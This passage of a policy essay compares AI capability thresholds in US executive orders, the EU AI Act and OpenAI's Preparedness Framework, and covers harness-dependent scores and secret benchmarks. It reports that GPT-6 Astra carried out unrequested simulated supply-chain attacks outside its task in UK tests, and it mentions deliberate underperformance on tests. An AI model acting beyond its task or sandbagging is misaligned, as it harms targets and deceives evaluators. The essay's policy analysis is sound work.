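No order published by early December appears to have amended EO 14409. On 29 September Trump signed EO 14434, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that agencies do not have to alter earlier presidential actions to match. Another order signed that day concerned a government website, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

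Also on 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord applies to the companies that signed it, regardless of how their models score. Microsoft is not one of the six, although in May Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) listed it among the companies that had agreements for government testing before release.

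Those agreements are with a small Commerce Department centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the closest thing the US has to a civilian tester. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

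There is dispute over how voluntary the system is in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the shutdown lasted nineteen days. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that companies now effectively need permission.

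The Center criticizes the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Both cases came before the framework was finished, so they are not evidence of how the NSA's benchmark works, but they show that the government has other ways to stop a release. A developer deciding whether to volunteer will presumably take that into account.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

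Companies used capability thresholds before the government did. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which grades models by how much they could help with cyberattacks and other serious harms. In the 2025 version, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a "High" model, and also during development if the model is "Critical".

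On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level. Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level, and it began releasing Astra two days later. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full abilities.

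OpenAI made this judgement itself, under a framework in which an internal group reviews the evidence and the company's leaders decide. The standard of proof also made a difference of 25 days, because a rule that applies when a company cannot rule out a danger takes effect sooner than one that applies only once the danger is established.

Outsiders could check part of the basis for OpenAI's decision to treat Astra more strictly. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model before release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on simulated targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits OpenAI's decision, but the Critical level is about what the model can do, and the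 figure describes what it did unprompted. Ordinary customers cannot repeat the test because their version has the filters on.

The next table compares OpenAI's threshold with the two governments' thresholds.

| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14409 | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Training compute | Results on a cyber benchmark | Ability to carry out severe cyberattacks |
| Who measures | The developer | The government | OpenAI |
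| Is the threshold public? | Yes, as a number | No | Yes, in words |
| Can the developer contest it? | Yes, with evidence | No published procedure | It makes the decision |
| What follows | Legal duties | A voluntary review | Safeguards the company has promised |

OpenAI can also change its own rules, and the government can change the NSA's threshold without telling anyone. Of the three thresholds, only the EU's would let an outsider with the right records work out whether a model belongs on the list.

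### Closer to the danger, and later

A capability test measures what a model can do, so it can deal with several cases that a compute threshold handles poorly. Inflection-2 crossed the EU threshold without being the best model of its time, and it would probably not have been designated under an NSA-style test. Training DeepSeek's V4-Flash took a quarter of the compute set by the EU threshold, but the model would still be designated if it proved to be good at hacking. Testers can also give a model tools and a large amount of inference compute, neither of which is included in a training compute total.

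The result comes late, though. By the time OpenAI could say anything about Astra's level, it had already built a model worth stealing.

Testing unfinished versions helps, and the US order lets developers ask about models still under development. But a model that passes in March may fail in May after more reinforcement learning, so an early pass would have to expire. The same problem continues after release, when another firm may train an open model further to make it better at finding software flaws. Nobody will have tested the new model, and nothing in the order's text triggers a new test.

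A capability threshold also produces a list of models, from which an inspector can't tell which sites to visit. A model is a set of files that can be in several data centres at once, and the cluster that trained it may now be used for other work. Unlike the 2023 US order, the text of the 2026 order includes no request for information about clusters or who holds a model's weights. A regulator that wanted to protect a covered model from theft would still need to find out which sites held copies.

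### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published the two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The lower score used ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The higher one used a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model during a long task. If a law had set its threshold at 80%, Astra would have been listed that day based on the higher score but not the lower one.

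ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models. The higher score seems more relevant for a safety threshold, because an attacker would use the best harness available. But harnesses improve, so a model could cross a threshold months after release without further training. A regulator would have to specify a harness in the rule, much as a regulator counting operations per second has to specify a number format.

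The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* runs is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The next table applies this to the British results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Runs allowed | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 6% |
| 5 | 82% | 28% |
| 10 | 97% | 48% |

The older model does about as well with five runs as Astra does with one. Only Astra would meet a 50% threshold with five or ten runs, and neither model would with one. For hacking, several attempts may well be realistic, since an attacker who fails can often try again.

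Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass such a test despite making a serious mistake along the way that only a record of every step would show.

A model or its developer may also underperform on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

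### Keeping the questions secret

The NSA has good reason to keep at least some of its benchmark secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to avoid the answers that would put it on the list. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that detailed tests of hacking ability could help criminals evaluate and improve their own systems.

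A secret threshold would also make it harder for companies to stay just below it, as many polluters do under the Clean Air Act by emitting, for example, 99 tons when the limit is 100. Secrecy helps less if a developer can submit successive versions of a model and learn each time whether it is covered.

The benchmark's secrecy mostly hurts people outside the NSA. Campus Technology notes that customers, researchers and smaller developers cannot tell whether the government applies its rules consistently. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that developers cannot see or contest the benchmark. A faulty question or an outdated test harness could put the wrong model on the list, and the people most likely to notice the error would not be able to see the benchmark.

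The secrecy is also a problem because the scheme is voluntary. A start-up that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether it should come forward. It can ask, but it must then show an unreleased model to an intelligence agency before learning whether the programme applies to it. Semafor raised this problem for companies that officials had not briefed.

De Mooy proposes a compromise modeled on export controls. For decades the US government has published the thresholds for controlled products, such as the key lengths of encryption software or the performance of chips, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could likewise publish which hacking abilities trigger a review but keep the test questions secret. De Mooy also wants fixed timelines and understandable results.

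Hiding the questions but publishing the abilities, the harness and the passing standard seems better than either extreme. It keeps most of the protection against gaming and most of the fairness. Withholding questions also does not require classifying the whole process. The National Institute of Standards and Technology started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data it withholds from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. However, publishing the standard would let developers aim just below it.

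### Compute first, then tests

A regulator can also use both kinds of threshold in sequence. Developers above a compute threshold submit their models for testing, and their duties depend on the results. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend roughly this approach. De Mooy suggests something similar for the US programme, in which developers would learn whether they face a review from a public screen based on compute or capability, and secret tests would follow.

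The US chemical programme worked this way, but used quantities of chemicals instead of compute. The EU separates the stages less clearly because its duties begin at the first stage. EO 14409 has no public first stage.

The main benefit is that the regulator has to run fewer tests. Suppose there are 1,000 new models, 10 of them dangerous, and a compute threshold selects 50, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The tests detect 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones.

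| | Test all 1,000 | Test the 50 above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models found | 9 | about 7 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | about 3 |
| Harmless models flagged | about 50 | about 2 |
| Spending per test on a $10 million budget | $10,000 | $200,000 |

The budget is CAISSI's for a whole year, but the other numbers are invented. A regulator could probably pay specialists to test a model properly with $200,000, but would be mostly limited to automated questions with $10,000. Having fewer false alarms also matters, because each one imposes undeserved duties on a company.

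The price is a higher number of misses, because a dangerous model has to get through both stages to be found:

share found = share above the compute threshold × share the tests recognise

In the example, the share of dangerous models found is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Perfect tests would raise it only to 0.8. If distillation and better training methods moved three more of the dangerous models below the threshold, the share found would fall to 0.45, and the regulator might not notice because its tests would still work as well as before.

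A regulator could limit this by testing a random sample of models below the threshold, or by acting on warnings, as the EU can when it designates a model below 10^25. Random tests would also let it estimate how many dangerous models the first stage missed. If it tested 95 of the 950 models below the threshold, it would have about a one in five chance of including at least one of the two dangerous ones. That chance is too low to rely on for catching them, but the results over several years would show whether the compute threshold should be lowered.

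The design also needs a rule for when to retest models, because a model can improve after its test. Retesting after every change would be unmanageable. A regulator could retest after large changes and at fixed intervals, but between tests its list would be based on an older version of the model.

Selecting models by tested capability works only if the regulator can get the models. A developer above the compute threshold could refuse a voluntary test, and the regulator would then know the size of the training run but not what the resulting model can do. The Congressional Research Service lists proposed bills that would make testing before release mandatory for some models. A law could also let the regulator treat an untested model as dangerous until the developer cooperates, as DHS could with chemical facilities that did not declare. That would give a developer with a harmless model a reason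 to submit it, but it would not help with a model whose training run the regulator doesn't know about.
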